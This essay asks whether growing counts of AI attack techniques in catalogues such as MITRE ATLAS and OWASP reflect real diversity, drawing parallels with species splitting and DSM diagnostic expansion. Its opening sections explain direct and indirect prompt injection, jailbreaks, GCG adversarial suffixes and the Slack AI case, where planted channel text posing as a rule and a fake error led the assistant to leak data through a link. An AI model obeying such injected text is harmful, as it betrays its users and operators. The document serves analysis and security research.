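# Do counts of AI attack techniques measure real diversity? Splitting, renaming and the incentives behind longer lists

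## What attack catalogues count

An attack catalogue is an organised list of ways to make an AI system misbehave, such as by leaking private data, ignoring its operator's rules or running an unauthorised command. Security teams use these lists to decide what to test, and researchers use them to look for gaps in their benchmarks. Government bodies, non-profit groups, companies and academics all publish catalogues, and their totals vary widely. One well-known list has ten items, while a recent audit of the research literature found 2,521. The newer catalogues deal mostly with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and much of their content covers prompt injection and jailbreaks.

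### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

An LLM takes in its input as one run of text: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any web page, email or file that the software fetches. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers word their injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the fetched data. The model should follow s and u but only read d. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text x somewhere in C so that the model obeys x and thereby breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user meant by u.

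The injection is direct if x is in u, where the attacker is the user and types it in. It is indirect if x is in d, where someone else has put the text in a document, an email or a web page that the system reads during its ordinary work. The user may never see that text.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works, so their categories overlap but neither contains the other. Getting a translation tool to write code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If a model has no operator instructions to override, getting forbidden content from it is only a jailbreak.

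Catalogues differ on whether jailbreaking is separate from prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of risks to LLM software, and its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for the two. (An entry is any item that a catalogue lists and counts, at whatever level.) The same attacks therefore make one entry in OWASP's list and two in ATLAS.

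### What the name of an attack describes

An attack's name may refer to its goal, its delivery, its construction or its search method. Damianakis and Psounis separate these, and much of the confusion over totals comes from catalogues that mix them.

The goal is the kind of thing the attacker wants, such as stolen data, the text of the system prompt or harmful content. Delivery is how the text reaches the model. It covers direct or indirect placement, the channel (email, web page, uploaded file), the medium, any trick that hides the text from human readers, and whether the attack is spread over several turns of conversation. Construction is how the attacker builds the text, such as with a plain order, a claim of authority, a fake system message or an encoding. The search method is how the attacker found wording that works: by hand, with another LLM or with an optimisation program.

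Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The goal is data theft. The attacker can deliver the text in an email or a shared document, construct it as a bare command or as a message from the boss, and write it by hand or have a program try thousands of wordings. These choices are independent. If a catalogue covers two goals, two channels, two constructions and two search methods, the same attacks produce sixteen entries when the compiler lists every combination, eight when the compiler lists each option once, and two when the compiler lists only delivery channels.

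Catalogues can count the same real attack differently. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program published in 2023, uses a model's gradients to find a string of apparently meaningless characters that gets the model to comply. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), the literature audit behind the figure of 2,521, records GCG and the "adversarial suffix" it produces as two separate attack groups. Damianakis and Psounis classify only the string, not the program, and usually treat it as another case of a technique they already list.

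### One entry in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) summarizes the standard meanings of ATT&CK's terms. A tactic is why the attacker acts, a technique is how, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. One technique can serve several tactics, so counting the filled cells of the ATT&CK matrix can give a larger number than counting techniques.

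MITRE's ATLAS lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, *LLM Prompt Injection*, and defines it broadly as crafting prompts that make an LLM act in unintended ways. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, shows it under the tactic Execution, which covers ways of getting attacker-controlled code to run. The entry has three sub-techniques. In *Direct*, the attacker injects text as a user of the LLM. In *Indirect*, the text comes in through a separate data channel, such as a database or a website. In *Triggered*, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection.

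The third sub-technique, Triggered, is defined by when the text takes effect, while Direct and Indirect are defined by where it comes from. A malicious instruction in a stored document that takes effect only when the user does a particular thing seems to be both Indirect and Triggered. This overlap is a minor fault at most in a reference work, since a defender may want to read about triggers separately, but it means the three sub-techniques need not be three separate sets of attacks.

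ATLAS also holds case studies, each of which records a single incident or demonstration. In case study AML.CS0035, from August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that the AI assistant in the workplace chat program Slack was open to data theft. As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the attacker posts text in a public channel and the assistant later retrieves it. The text presents the attacker's wish as a plain rule and imitates a system error with a link to click, and the data leaves through the link. ATLAS classes this as an indirect injection. A scheme that sorts by construction would find two constructions in the same incident, the supposed rule and the fake error.

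A technique is a kind of attack and a case study is one instance, so ten more incidents like Slack's would add ten case studies but perhaps no techniques. MITRE counts the two separately, and its *Updates* (2025) report 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release. The same notes introduce a maturity label whose lowest grade, "feasible", marks techniques that have worked only in research settings, so the technique count includes some that no criminal is known to have used.

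### Who keeps the lists, and what for

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS for people who defend working AI systems. It launched the first version with Microsoft in 2020 and now issues a release every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens among the companies that contributed to the recent additions.

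The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to help busy people decide what to fix first. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with the current edition and addresses it to developers, architects, security teams and executives. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the list begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving an AI agent more freedom to act than its job requires) and ends with improper output handling.

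NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, exists largely to standardize vocabulary. The 2025 edition has a glossary and draws on more than 400 references. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) explains that NIST sorts attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective. *Securing AI Systems*, a beginner's guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, has its own short catalogue of eleven types of attack, sorted by technical method.

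Security companies keep taxonomies to organise their testing and detection work and, no doubt, to impress customers. One of them, HiddenLayer's APE, groups prompt techniques into eight tactics by the mechanism that each exploits. (ATLAS uses the word "tactic" for the attacker's purpose, so HiddenLayer's eight tactics and ATLAS's sixteen are different sorts of thing.)

Researchers usually publish a taxonomy as part of a paper, and its upkeep depends on them. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built theirs to find which attacks public benchmarks don't test. Damianakis and Psounis want theirs to guide red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, and they promise to update it as new exploits appear.

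### The totals side by side

The most recent ATLAS figures come from CyberDefenders' glossary page *MITRE ATLAS*, which gives roughly 101 techniques for the May 2026 release, or about 170 including sub-techniques. The other totals come from the catalogues' compilers, except for HiddenLayer's, which Damianakis and Psounis report.

| Catalogue | Total | What one item is | What separates one item from the next |
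|---|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | 6 | class | the part of the injected text that the attacker changes |
| HiddenLayer's APE | 8 | tactic | the mechanism exploited |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | 10 | ranked risk | the kind of weakness or harm in an application |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | 11 | attack type | the technical method |
| MITRE ATLAS, May 2026 | about 101 | technique | the attacker's purpose, then the method |
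| Iyer and colleagues | 2,521 | attack group | the name in the literature, after the merging of aliases |
| Damianakis and Psounis, collected attack texts | 444,498 | attack instruction | the exact wording |

The first and last rows come from the same paper, by Damianakis and Psounis. It also has two levels in between, with 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, so they could truthfully report any of four totals. Iyer and colleagues could likewise report 2,521 groups, the 507 "leaves" (the lowest categories of their taxonomy) that the groups fit into, or the 24 cells of the grid that holds the leaves. The 507 leaves include 106 with no attack in the corpus, which the researchers added because such attacks appear elsewhere in the security literature or seemed possible, and 77 that are methods for generating attacks.

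Variants, the level below all the categories, are single versions of a technique with fixed wording and settings. Their number has no useful upper limit. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that an LLM reads) allows about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of just fifty tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but paraphrase alone can turn one working attack into thousands of different strings. To reach a total of manageable size, someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

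People lose track of what is being counted even within a single catalogue. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, says ATLAS has "170 techniques", while CyberDefenders says it has 101. Both give 16 tactics. EC-Council's figure most likely includes sub-techniques, but a reader who saw 101 first and 170 later could easily conclude that ATLAS had grown by two thirds.

Even if compilers agreed on what unit to count, they could still divide attacks by different properties. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier schemes with 1,488 categories in total. They could match 779 of these to at least one of their own classes, which are based on how an attack is constructed. The other 709 divide attacks by something else, such as the goal, the channel or the stage of the operation. Adding up categories from such different schemes would not give a count of any one kind of thing.

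Crosswalks, published tables that map one catalogue's entries to another's, show the mismatch. In Kiribuchi and colleagues' crosswalks, their single type "prompt injection" corresponds to six entries in the NIST report and four in ATLAS. But NIST's one entry for "reconstruction" corresponds to three items in the Japanese guide, so neither list is consistently more detailed than the other.

Some entries also overlap within a single catalogue. NIST sorts attacks by system and objective, so an attack that serves two objectives can appear twice. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning, which is tampering with the model itself, has three NIST identifiers, and that the entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe identical attacks under different objectives. They say this repetition makes the taxonomy harder to use. It may help a reader who starts from an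 objective, but it means that the number of identifiers can't be used as a count of distinct attacks.

The OWASP Top 10 has a different defect as a measure, because its title fixes the total at ten however many new methods attackers invent. At least one of the current ten risks, misinformation, can cause harm without an attacker.

None of this makes the catalogues unfit for their purposes, but a count of 2,521 against ten is no evidence that the longer list covers more kinds of attack. Comparing a catalogue with its own earlier version is safer, because its compilers will usually have kept roughly the same unit and axis, but a rise can still have several causes. The compilers may have added a previously unrecorded attack. They may also have split an old entry in two, given a former sub-technique a full entry, listed a second name for an attack already present, or begun to cover a kind of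 system that they used to leave out. Each of these changes raises the total, so even when the unit and axis stay the same, a higher total does not by itself show that the number of distinct attacks has risen.

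## Species splitting and the difference between discovery and inflation

Biologists have argued about the same problem in lists of species. R. B. Sharpe's catalogue of the world's birds, finished in 1909, had 18,939 species, while Ernst Mayr's count in 1946 had 8,616. The number fell because taxonomists had begun to treat many local forms as subspecies of more widespread species. Current lists have between 10,175 and 11,158 species. According to *Performance of a points-based scoring system for assessing species limits in birds*, the recent rise comes more from redrawing the boundaries between species than from discovering new birds.

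Isaac, Mallet and Mace gave this sort of growth its usual name in *Taxonomic inflation* (2004). They argued that species totals were rising mostly because taxonomists had changed how they defined a species and were raising known subspecies to full species, and much less because of new discoveries.

In March 2007 the World Wildlife Fund announced a new species of clouded leopard from Borneo and Sumatra, and the London *Times* put its picture on the front page. *New Taxonomy and the Origin of Species* (Meiri and Mace, 2007) points out that Georges Cuvier had described the animal in 1823 and that later taxonomists had made it a subspecies of the mainland leopard. New anatomical and genetic work then suggested that it should be a species, so a sub-entry became a full entry. Meiri and Mace considered this typical of a period in which the world list of mammals grew from 4,659 species in 1993 to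 5,418 in 2005.

### Why one definition gives more species than another

The dispute is between two definitions of a species. Under the biological species concept, a species is a population, or a set of populations, that does not interbreed with others in the wild. Under the phylogenetic species concept, which Joel Cracraft proposed in 1983, a species is the smallest population that differs from others in some heritable way.

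Suppose a few lizards reach an island, and after many generations all their descendants have blue throats, while the mainland lizards still have brown ones. The colour is heritable and reliably distinguishes the two populations, so a taxonomist using the phylogenetic species concept can name two species. A taxonomist using the biological species concept needs a reason to think the lizards would not interbreed if they met. Gippner, Ruthsatz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* that barriers to breeding usually take longer to develop than distinguishing traits. So at any given time, more populations have a distinguishing trait than have a barrier to breeding.

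The biological concept is also hard to apply when a sea separates two populations, because nobody can observe whether they would interbreed. Taxonomists must judge by comparing them with related species that do live side by side. The phylogenetic concept avoids this problem and lets taxonomists use any available evidence, including DNA. Critics worry that it sets no natural limit on splitting, because with enough DNA a biologist can find some small difference between almost any two populations.

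The choice of definition greatly affects the total. Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, collected cases in which researchers had classified the same group of organisms both ways, and found 48% more species under the phylogenetic concept. Since the organisms were the same, fieldwork can't explain the gap. Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, applied a similar concept to a sample of 200 bird species from a list of 9,159, and their results suggest that the world total for birds could double or treble. They think tradition has kept the number of bird species too low, so they don't regard the increase as inflation.

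Splitting has gone furthest in primates. *Predictors of taxonomic splitting and its role in primate conservation* (Creighton, Luo and colleagues, 2021) compared a 1982 list of 181 species with the 503 that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) listed in 2016. Only 40 of the added species had no earlier record as a subspecies or population of another species, and the researchers could not tell whether these 40 were newly found animals or further splits. So at least seven-eighths of the net growth came from primates that taxonomists already knew.

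### Inflation or progress?

The best-known reply is Sangster (2009), *Increasing numbers of bird species result from taxonomic progress, not taxonomic inflation*, which examined 747 proposals, published between 1950 and 2007, to change the rank of a bird. If a new definition of species had caused the growth, the growth should have started with that definition, relied on its criteria and needed little new evidence. Sangster found that the trend towards more species began at least two decades before the phylogenetic species concepts appeared. New taxonomic data supported 84.6% of the newly recognised species, and 63.4% did not depend solely on those concepts' criteria. Sangster concluded that the evidence did not support the inflation hypothesis and that "taxonomic progress" better described the increase.

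Sangster's later survey, *The application of species criteria in avian taxonomy* (2013), further weakens the inflation argument. It covers 329 descriptions of new bird species and 808 proposals to change a bird's rank. Taxonomists have used diagnosability, meaning a reliable way to tell two populations apart, throughout the period since 1950, and more than any other criterion. Diagnosability led to promotions only slightly more often than reproductive isolation did. In practice, taxonomists seem to mix criteria freely, even though theorists debate rival species concepts.

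These figures contradict the charge that ornithologists reclassified birds without learning anything new about them, but they don't show that anyone found more birds. All 747 proposals concerned the rank of a bird already known to science, and a good recording of a known bird's song can be excellent evidence for a split without revealing a new bird. Isaac and colleagues could also point to the other 36.6% of the new species, which rested on phylogenetic criteria alone.

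Gippner and colleagues test for inflation without relying on taxonomists' reasons for splitting a species. They define inflation as growth in species counts that comes from giving species rank to populations with little or no barrier to interbreeding. To measure the barrier, they use hybrid zones, the areas where two populations meet and mate. A zone is narrower when the hybrids do badly, because genes from one side then don't get far into the other.

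In their data on 108 pairs of animals, pairs that had separated longer ago tended to have narrower hybrid zones, although within single groups the pattern was consistently significant only in amphibians. Wide hybrid zones in amphibians were associated with a separation of less than 2.6 million years, which gives a rough warning threshold for species whose hybrids nobody has studied. The number of newly described amphibian species below that threshold rose by 56% between 1980 and 2010, but they are still a small share of all amphibians. More fieldwork could account for part of the rise, because the 56% refers to the number of these young species and not their share of all descriptions.

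A definition can produce too few species as well as too many. In Oman, a recent revision split the surface-dwelling fish of one group into five species that differ subtly in colour and little else, but left a blind, colourless cavefish in the same species as its sighted neighbours. In *Cladistic species definitions can lead to under-representation of biodiversity from adaptive radiations*, Turner blames a preference for species that form complete branches of the family tree, because if the cavefish became a species, the surface fish it came from might no longer form a complete branch. Some of the surface species also hybridise with each other, so the revision does not follow the biological species concept either. Such a list counts some near-copies separately and misses an obvious difference, and the two errors partly cancel in the total.

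### Does money drive the splitting?

Some biologists suspect that rewards, as well as definitions, lengthen species lists. The usual argument is that conservation rewards splitting. Governments and charities tend to protect species, and a species with few members looks closer to extinction. Under one of the IUCN's criteria, a species can count as vulnerable if fewer than 1,000 mature individuals survive. A monkey species with 1,800 adults doesn't qualify under that criterion, but if a taxonomist splits it into two species of 900, both can. Anyone who wants to save the monkey therefore has a reason to favour the split.

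The albatrosses are the standard example of species allegedly split for the sake of conservation. Robertson and Nunn divided them into more species in 1998, and Penhallurick and Wink later alleged that they did so mainly because many countries' laws protected only species. In *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, Garnett and Christidis examined the wording of international conventions and of laws from several continents. None clearly excluded subspecies, and most explicitly included them. Australia spent a third of its money for threatened birds between 1992 and 1999 on threatened subspecies of birds that were safe as species. If Robertson and Nunn split the albatrosses to protect them, they didn't need to. They could still have mistakenly believed it would help, and Garnett and Christidis leave their motive open.

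More recent work suggests that the temptation to split species is real, but doesn't show that taxonomists gave in to it. In *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026) surveyed the expert groups that assess extinction risk. They warn that the risk of an animal being ignored as "only a subspecies" could be a powerful incentive to prefer species rank. In 14 of the groups, about one in nine, a single person made all the decisions about classification, and some of these people followed taxonomies they had published themselves. This creates an opportunity for bias, but it may also just reflect how few people know the animals well.

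Garnett and Christidis claimed in 2017 that splitting species brings in more money. Thomson, Pyle and colleagues replied in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (2018) that the pair had given no evidence for this. They noted that fishes make up 11% of the species protected under the US Endangered Species Act but receive 61% of the funding. This shows that money does not follow species numbers across large groups of animals. It doesn't settle whether a particular monkey gets more money after a split, which is what would matter to a taxonomist who cares about that monkey.

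Creighton and colleagues came closest to testing whether outside interest changes the species list. For each of 50 primate genera (groups of related species), they counted the species added since 1982 and compared that number with the number of papers on the genus in conservation and in molecular genetics. They also tested a biological explanation, that some genera had been split into more species because their populations were diverging faster. Their models allowed for region and the genus's initial number of species.

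The data did not support any of the three explanations. More conservation papers (p = 0.18) and more genetics papers (p = 0.21) were each associated with slightly fewer new species, but neither association was significant. The rate of divergence made no significant difference either (p = 0.48). Splitting also did not raise the share of a genus's species that were under threat. Garnett and colleagues cite another study that found such an effect in primates, so it is still unclear whether splitting affects threat ratings.

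The null result on motive is useful but limited. Paper counts are a crude proxy for money, as the researchers acknowledge, and a sample of fifty genera is too small to rule out a small effect. The design also compares primates only with each other. If taxonomists favoured splitting all primates because the public loves them, every genus would gain species and the comparison would not detect it.

The same suspicion arises in the shell trade. Collectors who want one of every species have a reason to buy each newly named one, so dealers have a reason to welcome new names. Maxwell and Rymer (2016), writing in the San Diego Shell Club's journal, treat taxonomic inflation as a problem for users of species lists and suggest disclosure as a partial remedy. The collectors' demand is plausible, but it is evidence only of a motive. Showing an effect would require finding that shells with a strong market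 are split more often than equally varied shells that nobody collects. Arguments about the rewards for longer lists in AI security need the same kind of comparison.

Inflated names can do harm even if nobody profits from them. Spanish law lists the capercaillie (a large grouse) of the Cantabrian Mountains as its own subspecies, although recent genetic data do not support the distinction. The population is critically endangered and badly inbred. Conservationists could bring in birds from elsewhere to restore its genetic variety, but Clavero, Naves and colleagues (2024), in *Taxonomic inflation as a conservation trap for inbred populations*, argue that stressing its uniqueness hinders this. The case is good evidence that a doubtful name can do harm, but it offers little evidence about why taxonomists created the name.

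### Two remedies

Kevin de Queiroz proposed a way to reconcile the rival definitions of species. On this view, a species is a lineage of populations that evolves separately from other lineages. Barriers to interbreeding, distinguishing traits and shared ancestry are evidence that two lineages have separated. They appear at different times and in no fixed order, and some never appear. *Two Invaders Instead of One*, a study of invasive beetles, quotes de Queiroz as writing that lineages "only have to be evolving separately" to be species. The approach is widely accepted, and *Phylogeography of the Anaspides richardsoni species clade (Anaspidacea, Anaspidesidae)* calls it the currently dominant species concept.

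De Queiroz's proposal separates the question of what a list should count from the question of how to recognise it. A taxonomist who cares about interbreeding and one who cares about plumage can then disagree about the strength of the evidence instead of about what to count. But the proposal doesn't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough. *A foundation monograph of Ipomoea (Convolvulaceae) in the New World*, a work on morning glories that adopts the proposal, accepts that some cases come down to judgement. The proposal can even encourage splitting, since it treats no single trait as essential. The beetle study warns that careless use would split invasive species just because their populations live on different continents. The Omani revision that overlooked the blind cavefish belongs to a research project that cites de Queiroz.

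In 2010, Tobias and colleagues set a threshold for deciding whether two disputed bird populations are separate species. They scored how much the birds in 58 closely related pairs differed in appearance, song, size and ecology. The members of each pair live side by side or in neighbouring ranges, and everyone accepts them as separate species. Tobias and colleagues used these scores to set the threshold, which disputed populations meet if their differences add up to at least 7 points.

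No single character can earn more than 4 points, so one difference is never enough, however striking. The rule also limits how many measurements of body and voice can count, because a bigger bird tends to have both longer wings and a longer tail, and these should not score as independent evidence. Where two populations meet, genetics takes priority. If the data show deep divergence or little exchange of genes, the populations are species without any scoring.

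BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the IUCN, uses these criteria. *Performance of a points-based scoring system for assessing species limits in birds* examined 397 new splits that compilers of a world checklist had made with the rule, excluding any that other taxonomists had already proposed. Later independent work had looked at 71 of them and supported 62, or 87%. All 13 splits that used the recommended sample sizes were supported. The rule also prevents some splits. Of 145 species that other authorities had proposed largely on molecular evidence, 25 scored below 7 and stayed subspecies.

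The result is encouraging, but the evaluators include people who devised the rule, and other researchers have examined only 18% of the splits. Almost nothing is known about what the rule misses. Later studies covered only six of the 196 populations it left unsplit, and found that three of them were separate species. One person did most of the scoring in the first round, which leaves room for the subjectivity that critics complain of. The evaluators themselves say the number 7 has no special significance. Its merits are that it comes from cases on which everyone agrees and that a sceptic can look up and dispute the score for each character.

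### An accounting identity for catalogues

The species dispute suggests a way to break down the growth of an attack catalogue. Between any two versions,

change in entries = discoveries + splits + promotions + synonyms + scope expansions − merges − removals.

A discovery is an attack that fell within the catalogue's scope but that no entry described, while scope expansion brings in systems or harms that the catalogue used to exclude. A split divides one entry into several and raises the total by one less than the number of resulting entries. A promotion turns a sub-entry into a full entry, which changes the total only if sub-entries weren't already counted. A synonym is a second name for a listed attack, a merge combines several entries into one, and a removal deletes an entry. Each change should go under only one heading, or the changes won't add up to the difference between the old and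 new totals.

Suppose a catalogue grows from 40 entries to 60. Its compilers have added five new discoveries, split one entry into four, promoted six sub-entries to full entries and added two synonyms for existing entries. They have also added seven known attacks on a type of system they used to ignore, merged three entries into one and removed one obsolete attack. The net change is 5 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 7 − 2 − 1 = 20. A reader who sees only the totals would think the field had discovered 20 new attacks, when it had discovered five.

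Count inflation is growth in entries beyond the growth in distinct attacks. In this example, the catalogue gained twelve distinct attacks, five from discovery and seven from wider scope, and lost one, for a net gain of eleven. The other nine entries are inflation, which equals the splits, promotions and synonyms minus the merges. The catalogue covers more than it did, so the seven attacks from wider scope are not inflation, but they don't show that attackers have invented anything.

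On this definition, the clouded leopard adds one to inflation even if it deserves to be a species, because the old list already covered the animal under another heading. A list can therefore inflate and improve at the same time, which removes much of the conflict between Isaac and Sangster. Isaac and colleagues were right that a longer list of species did not mean explorers had found that many more animals, and Sangster was right that most of the new bird species had new evidence behind them. Critics of psychiatry's manuals make a similar complaint about "diagnostic inflation", and there too a new category may better describe patients whom doctors were already seeing.

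Filling in the identity for a real catalogue such as ATLAS requires a record of what happened to each entry, preferably a crosswalk between versions. It also requires a single standard, applied to both versions, for when two attacks are distinct.

### Counting near-copies for less

The identity still treats two attacks as either the same or different. Many pairs lie somewhere in between, and ecologists have a measure for that situation. Leinster and Cobbold proposed it in 2012 as a family of formulas, one for each value of a number q called the order:

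D = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, and the shares add up to 1. Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between types i and j, from 0 for completely unlike to 1 for identical. The types need not be species: *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) uses the formula for the places that appear in AI-generated pictures. At order 2 it reduces to

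D = 1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

The sum at the bottom is the average similarity of two random draws from the collection. If different types have no similarity, it is the chance of drawing the same type twice, as *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) explains. D is an effective number of types. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) interprets it as a number of completely dissimilar species, because a community of n equally common species that share no similarity has a diversity of exactly n.

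If a catalogue lists four unrelated attacks, each with a share of 1/4, two random draws match with probability 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. The effective number of types, D, is therefore 4, the same as the plain count. Suppose one attack is then split into five near-copies, each with a share of 1/20 and a similarity of 0.95 to each of the other four copies. The three untouched attacks contribute 3 × (1/4)² = 0.1875 to the sum. The copies contribute (1/20)² × (5 + 20 × 0.95) = 0.06, where the 5 is each copy paired with itself and the 20 is the number of ordered pairs of different copies. The total is 0.2475, so D rises only to about 4.04, although the catalogue has grown from four entries to eight.

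This works only if p and Z are sensible, and choosing them takes judgement. An attack's share, p, could be its share of real incidents, its share of a benchmark's tests, or the same for every entry. Similarity, Z, could depend on wording, mechanism, or whether the same defence stops both attacks. The table shows how much these choices change the result. It also includes the result at order 0, where the formula becomes D = Σᵢ pᵢ / (Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ).

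| Catalogue | Entries | D at order 2 | D at order 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated attacks, equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One split into five copies, similarity 0.95, old share divided among them | 8 | 4.04 | 4.04 |
| The same split, but every entry gets a share of 1/8 | 8 | 2.37 | 4.04 |
| The same split, old share divided, similarity set at 0.5 | 8 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| The same split, every entry gets 1/8, similarity set at 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
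| No split, but a fifth unrelated attack with a share of 1% | 5 | 4.08 | 5 |

If every entry gets an equal share, the split lowers the catalogue's measured diversity at order 2, because near-copies now hold five-eighths of the weight. If the compiler also treats the copies as completely dissimilar, the measured diversity is the full eight. Anyone who publishes a value of D should therefore publish the shares and similarities behind it, and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible values.

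In the last row, a completely new but still rare attack raises D at order 2 by only 0.08, not much more than the worthless split did. High orders give most weight to common types, so they are useful for measuring how varied today's attacks are but not for detecting discoveries. Order 0 counts the new attack fully and still largely ignores the near-copies. However, a compiler can raise it by adding attacks that are real though trivial.

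Similarity is the easier of the two inputs to manipulate because there is no agreed way to measure it for attacks. Ecologists who lack better data sometimes take it from the classification itself, counting two species in the same genus as more alike than two in different genera; *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) gives this as an example. Doing the same with an attack catalogue would be circular. A compiler could promote a sub-technique to a full technique, which would lower its official similarity to its former siblings and raise D even though nobody had found a new attack.

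## Expanding diagnoses in psychiatry

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association has published since 1952, is psychiatry's counterpart to the species lists. For each disorder, it gives the symptoms a patient must have, often how long they must have lasted, and which other explanations the doctor must rule out. Since the third edition, in 1980, many disorders have had a checklist that requires, for example, any five of nine symptoms. Cooper explains in the encyclopedia article *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)* that the contents matter well beyond psychiatry because American insurers routinely require a DSM diagnosis before they pay for treatment, schools may have to give extra support to children with particular diagnoses, and researchers choose their subjects by DSM category.

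Allen Frances led the task force behind DSM-IV and later became the best-known critic of DSM-5, published in 2013. He warned that it would bring "diagnostic hyperinflation" and make mental illness seem to be everywhere. The psychologist Nick Haslam writes in The Conversation that DSM-5 dropped a rule against diagnosing depression in recently bereaved people and added disorders for mild cognitive decline, binge eating and frequent temper outbursts in children.

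This charge conflates three changes. The manual may list more disorders, the criteria for an existing disorder may become looser, and doctors may diagnose more people. Even if the manual does not change, the number of people with a diagnosis can rise because more people fall ill or seek help, or because doctors stop following the criteria.

In a *New York Times* article of June 2025, Frances blamed changes in the DSM for part of the rise in autism diagnoses, including cases where doctors had mistaken social awkwardness for autism. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab replied in *Overdiagnosis and Diagnostic Chaos* that DSM-5 requires persistent social deficits, repetitive behaviour, early onset and significant impairment, so a doctor who diagnoses autism in someone who is merely awkward is ignoring the manual. Cooper cites a 2008 study in which most of a sample of children diagnosed with Asperger's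 disorder, a milder form of autism, did not meet the DSM-IV criteria for it. That supports Aftab, though Frances could answer that a new label with an unclear boundary makes such mistakes more likely.

### How many disorders?

Everyone agrees that the list has grown since 1952, but published totals differ.

| Edition | Year | Number of disorders |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-I | 1952 | 106 or 108 |
| DSM-II | 1968 | 182 |
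| DSM-III | 1980 | 265 |
| DSM-III-R | 1987 | 292 |
| DSM-IV | 1994 | 297 or 354 |
| DSM-IV-TR | 2000 | 365 |
| DSM-5 | 2013 | 541, or about the same as DSM-IV |

*A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* gives 297 diagnoses for DSM-IV, while *The DSM: mindful science or mindless power?* gives 354. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* gives 365 for DSM-IV-TR, although that edition revised the explanatory text and left nearly all the criteria unchanged. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives 541 for DSM-5, almost 50% more than the DSM-IV-TR figure. Yet the chair of the DSM-5 task force had said that this would be the first revision not to increase the number of disorders, according to *Expansion of the Concept of Mental Disorder in the DSM–5* (Boysen and Ebersole, 2014).

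The most likely explanation is that scholars use different counting rules. They must decide whether to include subtypes, catch-all diagnoses for patients who fit nothing else, and separate versions of a disorder caused by different drugs. Cooper points out that DSM-5 also lists antisocial personality disorder in two chapters. It puts DSM-IV's three disorders of reading, writing and mathematics under one heading, "specific learning disorder", which a scholar could count as one disorder or three. The next edition may be even harder to count, since the association's plans would let doctors make either broad or specific diagnoses, according to Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026).

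Much of the early growth came from splitting. DSM-II had 72% more diagnoses than DSM-I, and Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, notes that this was often because one old entry had become several, as when "sexual deviation" became eight. DSM-III then broke up the neuroses, and *Minding our Minds* describes how "phobic neurosis" alone became five phobic disorders. Zimmerman and Spitzer argued that finer specification accounted for almost all the growth in labels, though Spitzer had led DSM-III and was partly defending his own manual. If they are right, most of the extra entries did not extend diagnosis to healthy people.

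### New kinds of case and milder cases

Haslam distinguishes two ways the idea of mental disorder can widen. Horizontal expansion adds new kinds of problem. For example, DSM-I listed sleepwalking as its only sleep disorder, and DSM-II added others.

Vertical expansion brings in milder cases of a problem that the manual already recognises. For a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, DSM-III required an event "outside the range of usual human experience". DSM-III-R allowed threats to a patient's family or friends, and DSM-IV allowed more kinds of indirect exposure. Boysen and Ebersole cite a study in which counting indirect trauma raised the share of people reporting a trauma by 69%. DSM-5 reversed part of this expansion by excluding some of the indirect exposure that earlier editions had allowed.

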